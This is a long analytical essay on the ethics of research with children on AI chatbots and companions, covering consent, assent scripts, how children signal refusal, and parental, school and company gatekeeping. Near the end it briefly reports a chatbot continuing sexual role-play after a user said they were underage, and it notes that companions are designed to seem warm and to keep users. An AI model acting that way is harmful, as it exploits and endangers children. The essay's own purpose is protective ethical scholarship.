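Children understand what will happen to them in a study before they understand why. Rona Abramovitch and colleagues (1991) described a psychology study to 21 children aged 5 and 6. Most could describe reasonably well what would happen, but only 10% understood why the researchers were doing it. Tara Burke and colleagues (2005) gave children age-appropriate information and found that 73% of those aged 6 to 9 understood a study's purpose, and 64% could name something bad about taking part. Only 24% could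 say what "research" was, compared with 72% of adults. More children probably understood the purpose in the 2005 study partly because they were older and partly because the explanations were better.

Cotrim, Granja and colleagues (2021), in *Children's Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies*, found that understanding was high and had no significant link with age. They gave a questionnaire to 52 Portuguese patients aged 10 to 17 who were about to have a heart scan during exercise. All of these children were within or above the Dutch changeover period, so the study provides little evidence about where competence begins. The scoring was also lenient. Each statement earned two points for "I agree" and none for "disagree", so a child who politely agreed with everything would get full marks. The study is not a replication of Hein's limits, since it used another instrument and no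 outside judgement of competence.

### A fixed age or a test for each child

A fixed age limit is clear and easy to apply, but some children below it can understand what taking part means and some above it cannot. Testing each child avoids this problem in principle. But Hein and colleagues, citing earlier research on children's doctors, note that clinicians who judge without a standard tool tend to find a child competent when she makes the decision they would have made for her. Individual assessment is therefore better than a fixed age only if researchers use a standard tool such as the MacCAT-CR.

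Waligora and colleagues favour an age threshold because they think researchers ignore vague rules. Their example is the Polish part of GABRIEL, a large study of the genetics of asthma, which took blood samples from children at school and had no procedure for asking for their assent. In a later questionnaire, completed by 706 of the children, aged 6 to 14, only 54% said their parents had asked for their opinion, and 42% said nobody had. Waligora and colleagues propose that researchers ask every child for assent from school age, about 5 to 7, and that committees could lower the age where that makes sense. They more or less admit that one badly run study cannot prove a clear threshold would have helped, but a threshold seems unlikely to have done harm.

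Hein and colleagues propose a higher age, 12, from which children would give full consent alongside their parents. They would assess competence individually in children between 10 and 12, and in older children whose competence is in doubt, such as some with intellectual disabilities. A university could adopt both proposals, since Waligora's threshold sets when a child must be asked and Hein's sets when the child's signature counts as full consent.

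Testing every pupil is unrealistic in school studies of chatbots. At 20 minutes each, interviewing the 600 pupils at Dana's school would take 200 hours. It would also change the sample, because pupils who failed would on average be younger and have lower IQs, and they may be the most likely to mistake a chatbot for a friend. Excluding them would protect them from a decision they could not make, but the study would then describe only children who understand things well. A quicker option is to interview about 30 pupils beforehand to check whether the chosen age suits the study, then treat everyone above it as able to decide unless there is a specific reason for doubt.

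### What a child has to grasp about a chatbot

The standard interview checks whether a child grasps the study. Where researchers hand out an AI companion or collect chats, the child also has to grasp that the companion is not a person, that a company may keep what she tells it, and that someone designed it to seem warm. These are mostly matters of appreciation. Dana could say in class that her companion is "just an AI" and still lie awake worrying that it will be hurt if she stops writing.

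By age six, children seem to understand that a voice assistant is an object. Xu and Warschauer (2020) asked children aged 3 to 6 to describe a Google voice assistant they had talked to. Most called it a machine or a device, but 17% called it a human or a girl, and others chose something in between. The children who thought it was a living being were all three years old, while every six-year-old classed it as an object.

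A child can know that a machine is not alive and still think it has a mind. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested 37 American children aged 6 to 10. The children watched a "SmartBot" write stories and make pictures, then answered yes-or-no questions about it and about a human teacher. All but two said the SmartBot was not alive, but about half said it could think for itself, and a similar share said it made decisions and chose to do things. Eight said it had feelings. Older children were no less likely than younger ones to give such answers.

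These figures need some caution. With 37 children, a result near 50% could be off by about 16 points either way, and only a strong age trend would have shown up. Langer and colleagues do, however, cite earlier research on smart speakers that found younger children overestimate a device's independence more. On the questions about choosing, deciding, thinking and always being correct, the children said yes only 46% of the time for Ms. Shelby, against 43% for the SmartBot. Few children can believe that a teacher doesn't think for herself, so some may have treated both as characters in a game. If so, the study is weaker evidence about the SmartBot than it seems. The children also came from a university's mailing list, and about half of the families earned more than $125,000 a year.

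Adults can also be mistaken about AI. Cohn and colleagues (2024) asked adults and children aged up to 12 whether Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was like a real person, and roughly 30 to 40% of each group said yes. A committee that required children to hold entirely correct beliefs about AI would expect more of them than of their parents.

### What happens to their words

There is much less evidence on whether children realise that a company may keep their conversations. Children do have ideas about privacy. *Data ownership judgments in childhood*, a 2026 paper, reviews research showing that six-year-olds know that some information, such as plans for a surprise party, is likely to be secret. Even four-year-olds think it is fine to pass on good things about someone but not bad things. At the time of that review, nobody knew whether or when children start to see data as a kind of property.

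A company's computers share information differently from people. Dietz and colleagues (2023) showed children videos in which a person told different things to two smart speakers. Adults inferred that both speakers would know everything the person had said, because they were connected through the internet. Some of the children assumed that each speaker knew only what it had heard, as two people would. A child who thinks this way may believe that telling a secret to the toy in her bedroom is like telling one friend.

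Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, report earlier findings that children worry about voice assistants but often don't understand how the devices listen, record and store what they hear. In their own study, eight children aged 6 to 11 played with three AI toys. The children tried to work out whether each toy was a friend, an authority or some other sort of social partner, and they tested and provoked it when it behaved strangely. Children can be curious and sceptical in this way without understanding what happens to the recordings.

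### Whether they see that the warmth is designed

The best experiment on warmth involved slightly older children. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Parents and children all read two short conversations, in random order, in which a chatbot helped a student whose group had ignored his or her ideas. In the warm version, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it was kind but mentioned that AI has no feelings and spoke in general terms about what many students experience.

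On a five-point scale, the young people rated the warm chatbot more human-like than the plainer one (4.0 against 3.3) and felt emotionally closer to it (3.6 against 2.8). They also trusted it a little more. Among those who gave a clear answer, 67% preferred the warm version and 14% the plainer one, compared with 53% and 29% of parents, who were choosing for their child. The young people who preferred the warm version reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships.

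These findings do not prove that 11- to 15-year-olds are deceived. The researchers asked how the chatbot came across, not whether participants believed it cared, and part of the "human-like" score measured how realistic it seemed and how clearly it communicated. Young people could find a chatbot human-like without believing it cares, just as people cry at films without thinking the characters are real. Participants also only read the conversations, and months of nightly chats might have a stronger effect or might make the chatbot less appealing. The two versions differed in tone as well as in the reminder about feelings, so the study cannot show which made the difference.

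The finding about anxious children still matters for consent, because the young people a study of companions most needs are those most attracted to the warmth, and they probably have the most difficulty keeping in mind that a company designed it. A study that admitted only children who can explain this would lose the users whose misunderstanding is part of what it set out to investigate. How much a child must understand should depend on what the researchers do. A ten-year-old who thinks her chatbot makes its own choices can still understand a questionnaire about how often she uses it. But if the team gives her a companion for four weeks, that belief affects what she thinks she is agreeing to.

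### What to expect at each age

The table combines the evidence on consent with the evidence on AI. Entries marked "inference" go beyond what any of these studies measured. The age bands are approximate because the studies used different age groups.

| Age | Taking part in a study | What the chatbot is | What happens to their words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Most 5-year-olds can say what they will do, but few can say why (Abramovitch and colleagues) | Most call a voice assistant a machine; some 3-year-olds think it is alive (Xu and Warschauer) | Inference: they know that a device hears them, but not that anyone keeps a recording |
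| 6–8 | Most can name something good or bad about a study, but few can define "research" (Burke and colleagues) | Nearly all say it is not alive, and about half that it thinks for itself (Langer and colleagues) | They know that some information is secret (*Data ownership judgments in childhood*). Inference: they don't connect this with a company |
| 9–11 | Competence becomes likely between 9.6 and 11.2 (Hein and colleagues) | Inference: they know it is a machine, but disagree about whether it makes its own choices | Inference: they can repeat that a company keeps chats, but may not apply this to their own secrets |
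| 12–15 | Usually competent when calm (Hein and colleagues) | They feel closer to a warm chatbot than to one that disclaims feelings (Kim and colleagues). Inference: most know that it is software | Inference: they understand storage, but underestimate who might read the chats later |
| 16–17 | Inference: close to adults when calm, less so under pressure | Inference: much like adults, some of whom also find Alexa like a person | Inference: similar to adults, who often do not read privacy terms either |

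The last column is almost entirely inference, although handing over chat records is probably the most sensitive thing researchers ask of a child in these studies. Researchers could fill it in without much difficulty by asking a few hundred children aged 6 to 17 whether what they type to a chatbot is still there after they delete the app, who can see it, and whether it could reach their parents or their school. Until then, a committee that approves the collection of chats from 11-year-olds is relying on a Dutch age limit from a study that did not cover chatbots.

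## How should a child's agreement be sought, and a refusal noticed?

The Dutch age limits concern whether a child can decide about a study alone. Most children in chatbot studies don't make that decision, because a parent has already consented and researchers ask the child only for assent. Ethicists disagree about the purpose of assent, and their views lead to different conclusions when a child responds awkwardly.

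In an invented example, a 6-year-old is trying out a talking AI tutor in a university playroom. The study won't benefit her, and her father has signed the consent form. Ten minutes into a half-hour session, she slides off her chair and says it's boring. She isn't upset, and she couldn't say what the study is about.

### What assent is for

In one common view, children gradually become able to run their own lives, and assent respects as much of this ability as they have. On a strict version, a refusal counts only if the child could also have given a meaningful yes. Waligora, Różyńska and Piasecki (2015), in *Child’s objection to non-beneficial research*, call this the capacity-based model. They find it in the Declaration of Helsinki, which, taken literally, protects a person's dissent only if they are able to assent. A researcher following this model could coax the 6-year-old back onto her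 chair.

In *Developing a new justification for assent*, Sibley, Pollard and colleagues (2016) argue that the idea of respecting a child's developing autonomy is confused. They say adults should follow a child's choice if it is autonomous, and they can't see what "partial respect" would mean for a choice that isn't autonomous and that a parent can overrule. This goes too far, since families often give a young child's opinion some weight in a decision without letting it settle the matter. But the objection does show that respect for developing autonomy gives a researcher little guidance when a parent and child disagree.

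Waligora and colleagues take a different view, treating assent mainly as protection from distress. They think a child who finds a study unpleasant or burdensome has reason enough to leave if it offers her no benefit, because taking part in such research is generous but never a duty. An adult can refuse to give a blood sample without reading the information sheet, and nobody may make her read it, so a child's uninformed refusal should be enough too.

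The comparison has a weakness, because parents often make children do generous things that an adult could skip, such as visiting a dull great-aunt. However, a researcher is not a parent and has her own interest in finishing the session. *Children and bioethics* (Spriggs, 2023) points to this conflict of interest and to how hard children find it to resist what adults propose. Even if a parent is entitled to insist on the visit, that doesn't entitle a researcher to keep an unwilling child in the session.

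Not every complaint has to end a session. Waligora and colleagues accept that researchers can fix an incidental problem and carry on. If a child is hungry or her chair is too hard, the researcher could offer her a snack or a place on the floor, then ask whether she wants to continue. If she still wants to leave, the session is over.

Sibley and colleagues propose a third view, that asking for a child's assent is valuable whatever she answers, because it teaches her how people make decisions and shows her that she matters. The researcher would ask the girl what was boring, explain why the second half matters, and talk it over with her and her father. Her father could then decide that she should finish what she started. This is hard to accept in a study that doesn't benefit her, and if adults invite her refusal and then ignore it, she may learn that they were only pretending to ask. Spriggs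 also doubts that research is a good place for these lessons, since parents can find less fraught places to teach them.

Protecting children from distress gives researchers the clearest rule for when to stop, and it works even for children who understand almost nothing about the study. It is much less useful for studying AI companions, because they are usually pleasant. An 8-year-old who happily tells a chatbot her secrets shows no distress, and may have no idea that a researcher will read them. Respect for her as a developing decision-maker is the better reason to tell her. Researchers studying companions therefore need both principles, respect to make sure the child knows what she is agreeing to, and protection from distress to let her leave without having to justify it.

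### What researchers do in practice

Cayouette, O'Hearn and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children*, reviewed 79 studies that enrolled children and mentioned assent in the title or abstract. Only 28 gave a minimum age for seeking it. The ages ranged from 5 to 13, with a median of 7.5, and about one in seven of the 28 studies explained its choice. Of the 79 studies, 33 didn't report how the researchers obtained assent, and only 13 reported what the researchers told the children.

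Only 14 studies reported how many children agreed, and the rates ran from 32% to 100%, with a median of 89%. Readers can't tell whether a rate of 100% means the children were keen or had no real chance to refuse. Two studies reported how many children they excluded for lack of assent, 14 of 84 in one and 2 of 32 in the other. Neither discussed the selection bias this might have caused.

Tait and Geisser (2017), in *Development of a consensus operational definition of child assent for research*, tried to reduce this variation with a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questionnaires without meeting. In the last round, 14 of 18 experts accepted a definition. It requires a researcher to tell the child at least why she is being asked, what will happen, how it might feel, and that she can refuse or leave at any time. The child then has to agree explicitly, without undue pressure.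 Her decision doesn't have to be rational, because the panel thought that standard would be too high for children.

The panel's priorities suit medical research better than research on chatbots. Each expert divided 100 points among the things a researcher might tell a child aged 7 to 11 in a study without treatment. The procedures received about 23 points on average, and confidentiality received less than one. That makes sense for a study of blood samples, but in a study that collects private chats, telling children who will see them should be among the top priorities. The panel also included no children and no one from outside the United States.

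Two Swedish-led papers from 2026, both about children with cancer, focus more on the people around the child. In *Why children's research assent matters*, Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues (2026) argue that adults should respect a child's choices and help her get better at choosing, for example by explaining a study in steps and returning to it later. Trusted adults can help or hinder this. A child may choose to leave the decision to her parents, which is different from adults excluding her. But the paper concludes that researchers should always respect her dissent.

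*Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research* (Norberg Wieslander, Frygner-Holm and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a parent's wishes shape a child's agreement. The researchers interviewed 11 children with cancer, 17 siblings and 9 parents. A 12-year-old said she had taken part more or less for her mother's sake. An 11-year-old first refused, and agreed after his parents asked the next day whether he was sure. A 9-year-old knew only that two people were coming to talk to him. Some parents said that children who had been too ill or upset to discuss a study at the start never got a proper explanation later.

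Gratitude to a hospital explains some of this willingness, and a university team with a chatbot can't expect that gratitude. But the three children just described were all siblings of the patient, so a child needn't be ill to feel loyalty to a parent. The interviews probably understate reluctance, because the sample included no family that had declined research. The interviews also took place weeks after the events, and most of the children had answered only three questions about assent as part of another project.

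Talking to the child separately may reduce this pressure. *Helping Them Decide* (Weisleder, 2020) describes an experiment by Annett and colleagues inside an asthma trial, in which 64 child–parent pairs heard about the trial either together or apart. Children told without their parents asked more questions and remembered more. A private conversation would matter even more for Dana, whose father doesn't know about her companion app.

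### The assent mat

*Beyond yes or no* (Mills, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a British project that worked with over 600 children aged 3 to 15 to design games about everyday legal problems. At first the team collected signatures from children of all ages, but the children were impatient to begin and signed without question. The team stopped asking children under 13 to sign and relied instead on an "assent mat", a set of laminated pictures that researchers went through at the start of every session.

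1. **Waving.** The researcher asks, "Are you happy to be here?" Most children shouted yes, but one remembered an unfinished letter to a pen pal, went back to class to write it, and joined in the following week.
2. **Privacy.** The researcher explains that nobody will use the children's real names, and that she will tell the school if she thinks someone is at risk of harm. Each child chose a fruit or vegetable as a name, and so did the researchers.
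3. **Questions.** Children can ask anything at any time. Younger ones also used this picture to find out the researchers' favourite animals.
4. **Recording.** The researcher explains any notes, photographs or recordings, and children can refuse each one separately. Some who were happy for the team to film their play, but not to appear on camera, performed it with puppets from behind a screen.
5. **Worries.** The researcher asks whom the children could talk to if something worried them. Many began by naming relatives or friends, but over time they learned which member of staff was responsible for child protection.
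6. **Stopping.** Children can leave an activity or the whole session. The team agreed quiet alternatives, such as reading, with teachers who feared that pupils would start opting out of lessons too.

The mat was tested without a comparison group, and its designers were the ones who judged it a success, so nobody knows how much better it works than a good conversation. The examples are still persuasive, since with only a signed form the letter writer would not have gone back to class. The mat also mattered most where parents had the least influence on who took part. In the schools that used opt-out permission, no parent withdrew a child, so every refusal came from the children.

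Mills and colleagues used written consent only for participants aged 13 and over. That cutoff matches the age set for online services in British data law, but it isn't based on evidence about what children understand. A team working with 13-year-olds could reasonably use the pictures as well as the form.

### How children refuse without saying no

Children can show what they want long before they can explain it. Mills and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues, which found that children as young as two expressed preferences without words and that written forms were unsuitable up to the age of about eight. Older children often refuse indirectly too, as they may think that agreeing once means they must continue, or that pupils don't say no to adults.

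*Resistive expressions in preschool children during peripheral vein cannulation in hospitals* describes three ways young children resist having a drip inserted: protest, escape and endurance. A child who is enduring a procedure is easy to mistake for one who is willing. *A Tale of Two Capacities* reports that Canadian guidelines count anxiety, embarrassment and acute stress as signs of distress.

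The left column below combines these signs with those that Mills and colleagues saw or drew from other research. The right column gives invented equivalents for a child who uses a chatbot at home.

| Sign | What it might look like with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Protest: complaining, pushing things away | Says "not again", or throws the tablet on the sofa |
| Escape: walking off, avoiding a particular researcher | "Loses" the charger, or hides when the researcher rings |
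| Endurance: putting up with it | Talks for exactly the required 15 minutes and never longer |
| Watching without joining in | Leaves the app open and lets it talk |
| Silence, hesitation, joking or nonsense answers | Types "poo" forty times, or replies "ok" to everything |
| Unhappiness, anxiety or embarrassment | Covers the screen, or goes quiet when someone mentions the chats |

None of these signs proves that a child wants to stop. A child who types "poo" forty times may be enjoying herself. A researcher in the room can ask, but one who sees only usage records may log a reluctant child as a user with "low engagement" and treat her refusal as a finding. Dana's false "never" on the questionnaire could also be a refusal, since it may have seemed the only way to keep the subject private. When these signs appear, someone on the team should talk to the child before deciding what they mean.

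### What helps children understand

Researchers have tried comics, videos and presentations, with mixed results. Weisleder describes a comic by Massetti and colleagues that explained a study to 20 children aged 7 to 12. Most rated it "excellent" or "very good", but the ratings measure whether the children liked the comic and found it clear, not whether they understood the study. O'Lonergan and Forster-Harwood found that children understood two medical procedures better from a presentation with embedded video than from a standard form.

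Blake, Antal and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension by Caregivers and Adolescents of Clinical Trial Information*, point out that the children with the paper form had nobody to go through it with them. They made a harder comparison by testing an interactive video with quizzes against a conversation with trained staff. The participants were 79 pairs of parents and teenagers aged 12 to 17 who were joining asthma trials. Everyone then answered 17 open questions, with a possible total score of 17 to 51.

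The teenagers scored 41.1 after the video and 42.3 after the conversation. The gap is small, but the results were too uncertain to establish that the video was as good. Parents did equally well with either format at first, and those who had watched the video remembered more 20 weeks later. The team didn't assign families to the two formats at random, so other differences between the groups may have affected these scores. For children, a video is best used to prepare for a conversation, not to replace it.

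Younger children may need time more than they need technology. *Using a Respectful Approach to Child-centred Healthcare (ReACH)* describes an approach that includes letting children play and get used to the setting before they decide. It reports that children aged 4 to 7 understood the explanations and asked relevant questions. This is the research team's own impression, but the approach is easy to copy.

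The easiest check is **teach-back**, in which the child explains the study in her own words and the researcher corrects any mistakes. Tait and Geisser's panel and Norberg Wieslander and colleagues both recommend it, although neither paper tested it. It works better than asking "Do you understand?", because a polite child may say yes even if she doesn't.

### A script for an 8-year-old

In an invented example, Idris is 8. His mother has given permission for him to join a four-week study. He would talk to Bean, a cartoon companion, for 15 minutes a day on a borrowed tablet, and answer a few questions each week about his friends and his mood. Ruth, a researcher, visits him at home. She has asked his mother to tell him beforehand that he can refuse, and not to ask him again if he does.

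**Explaining the study.** Ruth talks to Idris in the kitchen with the door open and his mother in the next room.

> "I want to find out what happens when children talk to Bean. Bean is a computer program. It can sound kind, but it isn't alive and you can't hurt its feelings. You'd talk to it for about 15 minutes a day. After four weeks I'll take the tablet back, and you won't be able to talk to Bean any more. Some of it might be fun and some might be boring. Doing this probably won't help you, but it could help us learn what's good or bad for other children."

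Telling Idris that Bean has no feelings may make him less attached to it, as Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests. This could weaken the effect the study is trying to measure. Ruth should still tell him, and publish her script so that readers know what the children heard.

**Who reads the chats.** At this age many children probably think that telling Bean is like telling one friend, so Ruth names everyone.

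> "Other people can see what you tell Bean. I read it, and so does Sam, who works with me. The company that makes Bean keeps a copy, and someone there could read it too. I won't show it to your mum. But if I'm worried that you or somebody else isn't safe, I'll have to tell a grown-up who can help, and I'll try to talk to you first."

Before Ruth can say this, she needs to know whether the company's parent accounts or local privacy law would let Idris's mother see the chats, and if so she has to tell him. The team's contract should also stop the company from using his chats to train its models, because nobody could easily remove them afterwards.

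The bin button on the tablet removes a chat from Idris's screen, but the team and the company still have their copies.

> "Pressing the bin is like throwing away a drawing after I've taken a photo of it. Your drawing is gone, but I still have the photo. You can ask me to get rid of my copy. I'll do it, and I'll make the company do it too. I can do that until the summer holidays. After that, I'll have added everyone's answers together, and I won't be able to take yours out."

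Ruth checks that Idris understands by asking what he would tell a friend Bean is, who can see what he says to it, and what he would do if he'd had enough on a Tuesday. If he forgets that the company can see the chats, she explains again and asks once more. If he still can't say who sees them, she offers him the weekly questions without Bean, so the team still has some information about children who find this part difficult.

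Idris chooses by pointing to a card for "yes", "no" or "not today", once about talking to Bean and once about answering questions. "Mum can decide" is an acceptable answer, as long as he knows he can still stop later. He doesn't sign anything. Ruth writes down what he said and who was in the room, and tells him that he keeps his book token even if he stops on the first day.

**Asking again each week.** In *Extending the Child-Centered Ethics Framework*, Sharma, Babai and colleagues looked back on twelve technology projects with children, including workshops on AI, and treated assent as continuing throughout a project. Ruth therefore makes a video call before the second, third and fourth weeks, and Bean stays locked until Idris says yes.

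> "You've done a week with Bean. You can carry on, change something, or stop. Some children stop, and nobody minds. Has Bean said anything you didn't like?"

By the second week Idris knows what talking to Bean is like, so his answer then means more than the one he gave in the kitchen. Between calls, Ruth rings him if he misses three days or gives a run of one-word replies, and the app doesn't send him a reminder.

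### Why the chatbot should not do the asking

It would be cheaper to have Bean ask, "Shall we keep talking next week?", and some children might find it easier to refuse a machine than an adult they are afraid of disappointing. But a child who likes Bean may not want to turn it down. An 8-year-old who believes Bean has feelings, as a few children in Langer and colleagues' study believed about their SmartBot, could keep talking out of kindness.

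Bean is also poorly suited to asking for assent because the company has a commercial reason to make it good at keeping users. Bean might phrase the question differently for each child, so the ethics committee couldn't approve the wording in advance. It might also miss a long pause before a yes, which Ruth might notice on a call.

A plain stop button, outside Bean's part of the screen, would make refusing easier without these problems. The button should always show the same words, and pressing it should never bring up a sad face or a plea to stay. If Idris tells Bean that he wants to stop, Bean should give a fixed reply saying that he can stop now and Ruth will ring him, and the app should alert her. Saying goodbye at the end of the four weeks needs a separate plan.

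Asking every week will lead some children to leave the study. If 60 start and 5% leave at each of the three calls, about 51 will finish. Those who leave are probably the most bored or uneasy, so an analysis of the 51 alone would make Bean look better than it is. Ruth should therefore ask each child who stops using Bean whether he would still answer the last set of questions, and the team should report how many stopped, when, and the reasons they gave.

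## Who besides the child decides, and when can a parent's permission be waived?

Idris's mother, an ethics committee and the company that makes Bean all had to agree before Ruth could ask Idris whether he wanted to talk to Bean. If Ruth had recruited him through his school, the head teacher would also have had to agree. These gatekeepers refuse for different reasons, so they keep different children out of research.

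### Parents

*Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports on a national survey of 572 American parents of children aged 5 to 17, published in November 2026 by Rosemary Martoma, a paediatrics researcher at Boston Children's Hospital, and her colleagues. Most of the parents (76%) were "not too comfortable" or "not comfortable at all" with AI-led therapy for their child. Parents tended to be more comfortable if their child had received behavioural therapy in the past year, or if they would accept AI-led therapy themselves. Using chatbots for everyday tasks made no detectable difference.

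Some parents who are uncomfortable with therapy chatbots might still agree to a supervised trial. But if comfort does predict permission, the trial would enroll mostly children who have already had therapy, and we would learn little about children who use a chatbot because they cannot get a therapist.

How much say parents expect also depends on what researchers want to collect. Van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023), in *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, showed 156 Dutch parents of 8- to 16-year-olds short videos about ten kinds of school research. The parents rated how appropriate opt-in and opt-out permission would be for each, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The table gives the ratings for six of the ten.

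| Kind of research | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Observing pupils | 5.06 | 4.74 |
| Questionnaire | 4.69 | 5.29 |
| Interview | 4.13 | 5.51 |
| Diary | 3.54 | 5.46 |
| Data donation (pupils hand over their own digital records) | 3.48 | 5.50 |
| Clinical study | 2.72 | 5.51 |

Asking for a child's chat records is a form of data donation, and only clinical studies got a lower rating for opt-out. The videos described methods, not topics, so a questionnaire about AI companions might worry parents more than these scores suggest. The sample was also small and came from an online panel, after the team dropped 48 people who failed an attention check. The ordering is still plausible, because it is easier for a parent to imagine a questionnaire than to imagine a stranger reading a year of messages.

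Parents also have to decide without knowing much about how their children use AI. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, and argues that their accounts of AI companions differ because parents can observe only part of the use. People who post on Reddit are not typical families, but children in other families also use companions on private devices. A father who gives or refuses permission because his daughter "only uses it for homework" may be wrong about how she uses it.

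### Schools

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts barred generative AI from most of their classrooms. Klein (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that both decisions grew out of parents' concern about technology in schools. Families who wanted their children to use AI in class, or to join a study of it there, lost that choice.

New York City stopped pupils up to eighth grade (about age 13) from using generative AI in school for one year, and barred companion chatbots in every grade. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) gives the number affected as nearly 600,000, two-thirds of the city's pupils. In the office's transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026), the mayor explains that he has not seen a study showing that AI benefits younger pupils, apart from research sponsored by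 companies that stand to profit.

His moratorium will make such a study harder to run, because researchers cannot compare middle-school classes with and without an AI tutor while it lasts. They could still ask pupils about using chatbots at home, if a principal agreed. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English keep the tools they need, so they may be the only children in the lower grades whom researchers could observe using generative AI in class.

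The city is allowing five pilots in high schools, for at most 50,000 students. Schools apply to join, and the district is preparing a "limited evaluation plan", according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. The schools that apply will probably be keener than the rest. Students in the pilots also take a longer course on AI than most other students, so if they write better essays by spring, the course could be the reason. The district could avoid both problems by choosing pilot schools at random from the applicants and giving the course at every school that applied. It would have to act quickly, because a citywide advisory group is due to make its recommendations in April 2027.

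The Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI on school laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 pupils, Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Until then, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The change surprised even members of the school board. A team halfway through a classroom study of an AI tutor would have lost its pupils' access without warning.

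The Los Angeles block mostly doesn't cover pupils' own phones, so it stops the use that teachers supervise but not the use that worries researchers. The district's filtering software can record app use to the second, and the district plans to share these records with families and teachers. Researchers who put an approved app on school laptops therefore could not promise pupils that their use would stay private.

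Schools can also push children into a study. In the British project that used the assent mat, Mills and colleagues asked a group of secondary pupils, when they first met them, whether they were happy to be there. Many said no, because they would miss PE or art. When the researchers told the pupils they could leave, the teacher said they were not allowed to and had to take part. The researchers explained to the teacher that taking part was voluntary, but the teacher did not give way, and the pupils did the activities.

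Afterwards the team excluded the group's work from its data. By then this was all it could do to respect the pupils' refusal, and the pupils had still missed PE. The researchers could have stopped the session, but they feared this would damage their relationship with the school and so the pupils' chance to take part later. Talking to teachers before later sessions prevented a repeat. Any team working in schools should have that conversation early, because a dataset doesn't show which pupils a teacher made stay.

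### Ethics committees

Committees seldom publish their reasons for refusing a study, so most of the evidence comes from studies they approved. Some of these approvals look inconsistent with each other. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle schoolers at a summer camp played a game in which they tried to spot an AI agent among the players. The team obtained parents' consent by email and the children's assent on the day, and blanked out the messages of anyone who lacked either.

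*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) analysed messages from 105,214 users of the gaming platform Roblox, some of them minors, without asking for anyone's consent. An ethics committee approved this after a review by its full board. The team had argued that seeking consent from so many people afterwards was impractical and might reveal who they were.

The difference has a reasonable explanation. The game exposed children to an AI that could imitate teenagers, and some felt "scared" or "weirded out" when it guessed their slang or interests. Reading existing messages on servers open to any registered user does not affect the people who wrote them unless the data leak. But this explanation covers only what researchers do to children, and a child might mind a stranger reading her messages far more than playing a game.

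It also makes public posts the easiest data to get. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) analysed posts by 4,172 people in the official Discord community for Character.AI and found that half of the most engaged users were aged 13 to 17. The posts give rich accounts of characters that teenagers built to comfort themselves or to try out identities. However, they come from enthusiasts who like discussing their characters with strangers, so they would leave out someone like Dana, who has told nobody about hers.

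Mills and colleagues cite research showing that university committees often treat young children as inherently vulnerable and impose rigid procedures that can exclude them. Their own committee was more flexible. Where schools found parents hard to reach, it let a teacher complete the form for a parent after explaining the project and getting the parent's spoken agreement. This makes it possible for families who struggle with long forms in English to take part.

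### Companies, and children who break the rules

A company can end a line of research by changing its product. Fortune (2025) reported that when Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, it first capped their use at two hours a day, then lowered the cap until the ban took effect, and added age checks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban affected about 10% of 20 million users, far below the half that Blake, Carter and Velloso found on Discord. Both figures could be right, since Discord attracts the keenest users, but a company's count also misses children who registered as adults.

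Age checks also change who stays on a platform. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one user describes leaving a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared hackers or being identified. Another told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language. After a ban, the children still on a platform are likely to be those who pass as adults, and they may well encounter its most harmful content.

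Independent researchers have little other access. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature, reports that companies closely guard their data, test results and products, and finds little scientific evidence on minors. It recommends laws requiring companies to disclose more. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, ten of which had specific provisions for minors.

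Researchers can interview children about breaking rules. Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues (2026), in *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, ran focus groups in Australia just after it banned under-16s from holding social media accounts. Fifteen people aged 12 to 16 explained how they and their friends got round the age checks. The law makes platforms responsible for enforcing the ban, so the children were not admitting to a crime. The team recruited through school newsletters and had parents' consent, which probably favoured families that were relaxed about the ban. Children hiding their accounts from their parents would have had good reason to stay away.

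Chat records need more care, because a child like Dana could lose her account by sharing them. Researchers who collect them should promise not to report her account and should remove usernames before anyone reads the text. They should not give a 14-year-old an adults-only companion, because they would then be breaking the company's terms themselves. An experiment therefore needs either a chatbot built for research or the company's cooperation, and the company can refuse studies that might embarrass it.

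### The case for not asking a parent

Teenagers who keep a companion secret from their parents are almost impossible to recruit through them. Research rules let a committee waive parental permission in some circumstances, and the case for doing so here rests on four premises:

1. The study carries no more than minimal risk.
2. The teenager is able to decide for herself.
3. Asking a parent would expose something private.
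4. Researchers cannot answer the question in any other way.

If the first two are true, a parent's signature adds little protection. The third means that asking for permission does harm, and the fourth means that not asking has a benefit. The strength of the argument depends on the study. Three useful test cases are an anonymous school survey about AI use, a review of intimate chats that teenagers hand over, and an experiment that assigns teenagers an AI companion for four weeks.

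The survey should qualify as minimal risk, since committees have approved more sensitive ones. Hunt, Robinson and colleagues (*Teen Dating Violence Victimization*, 2022) asked pupils at six high schools in the American Midwest about dating violence and whether they had ever had sex. The University of Illinois's committee waived opt-in parental permission. It accepted that such questions carry no more than minimal risk and that requiring signed forms would produce a smaller, less representative sample, as the next section explains.

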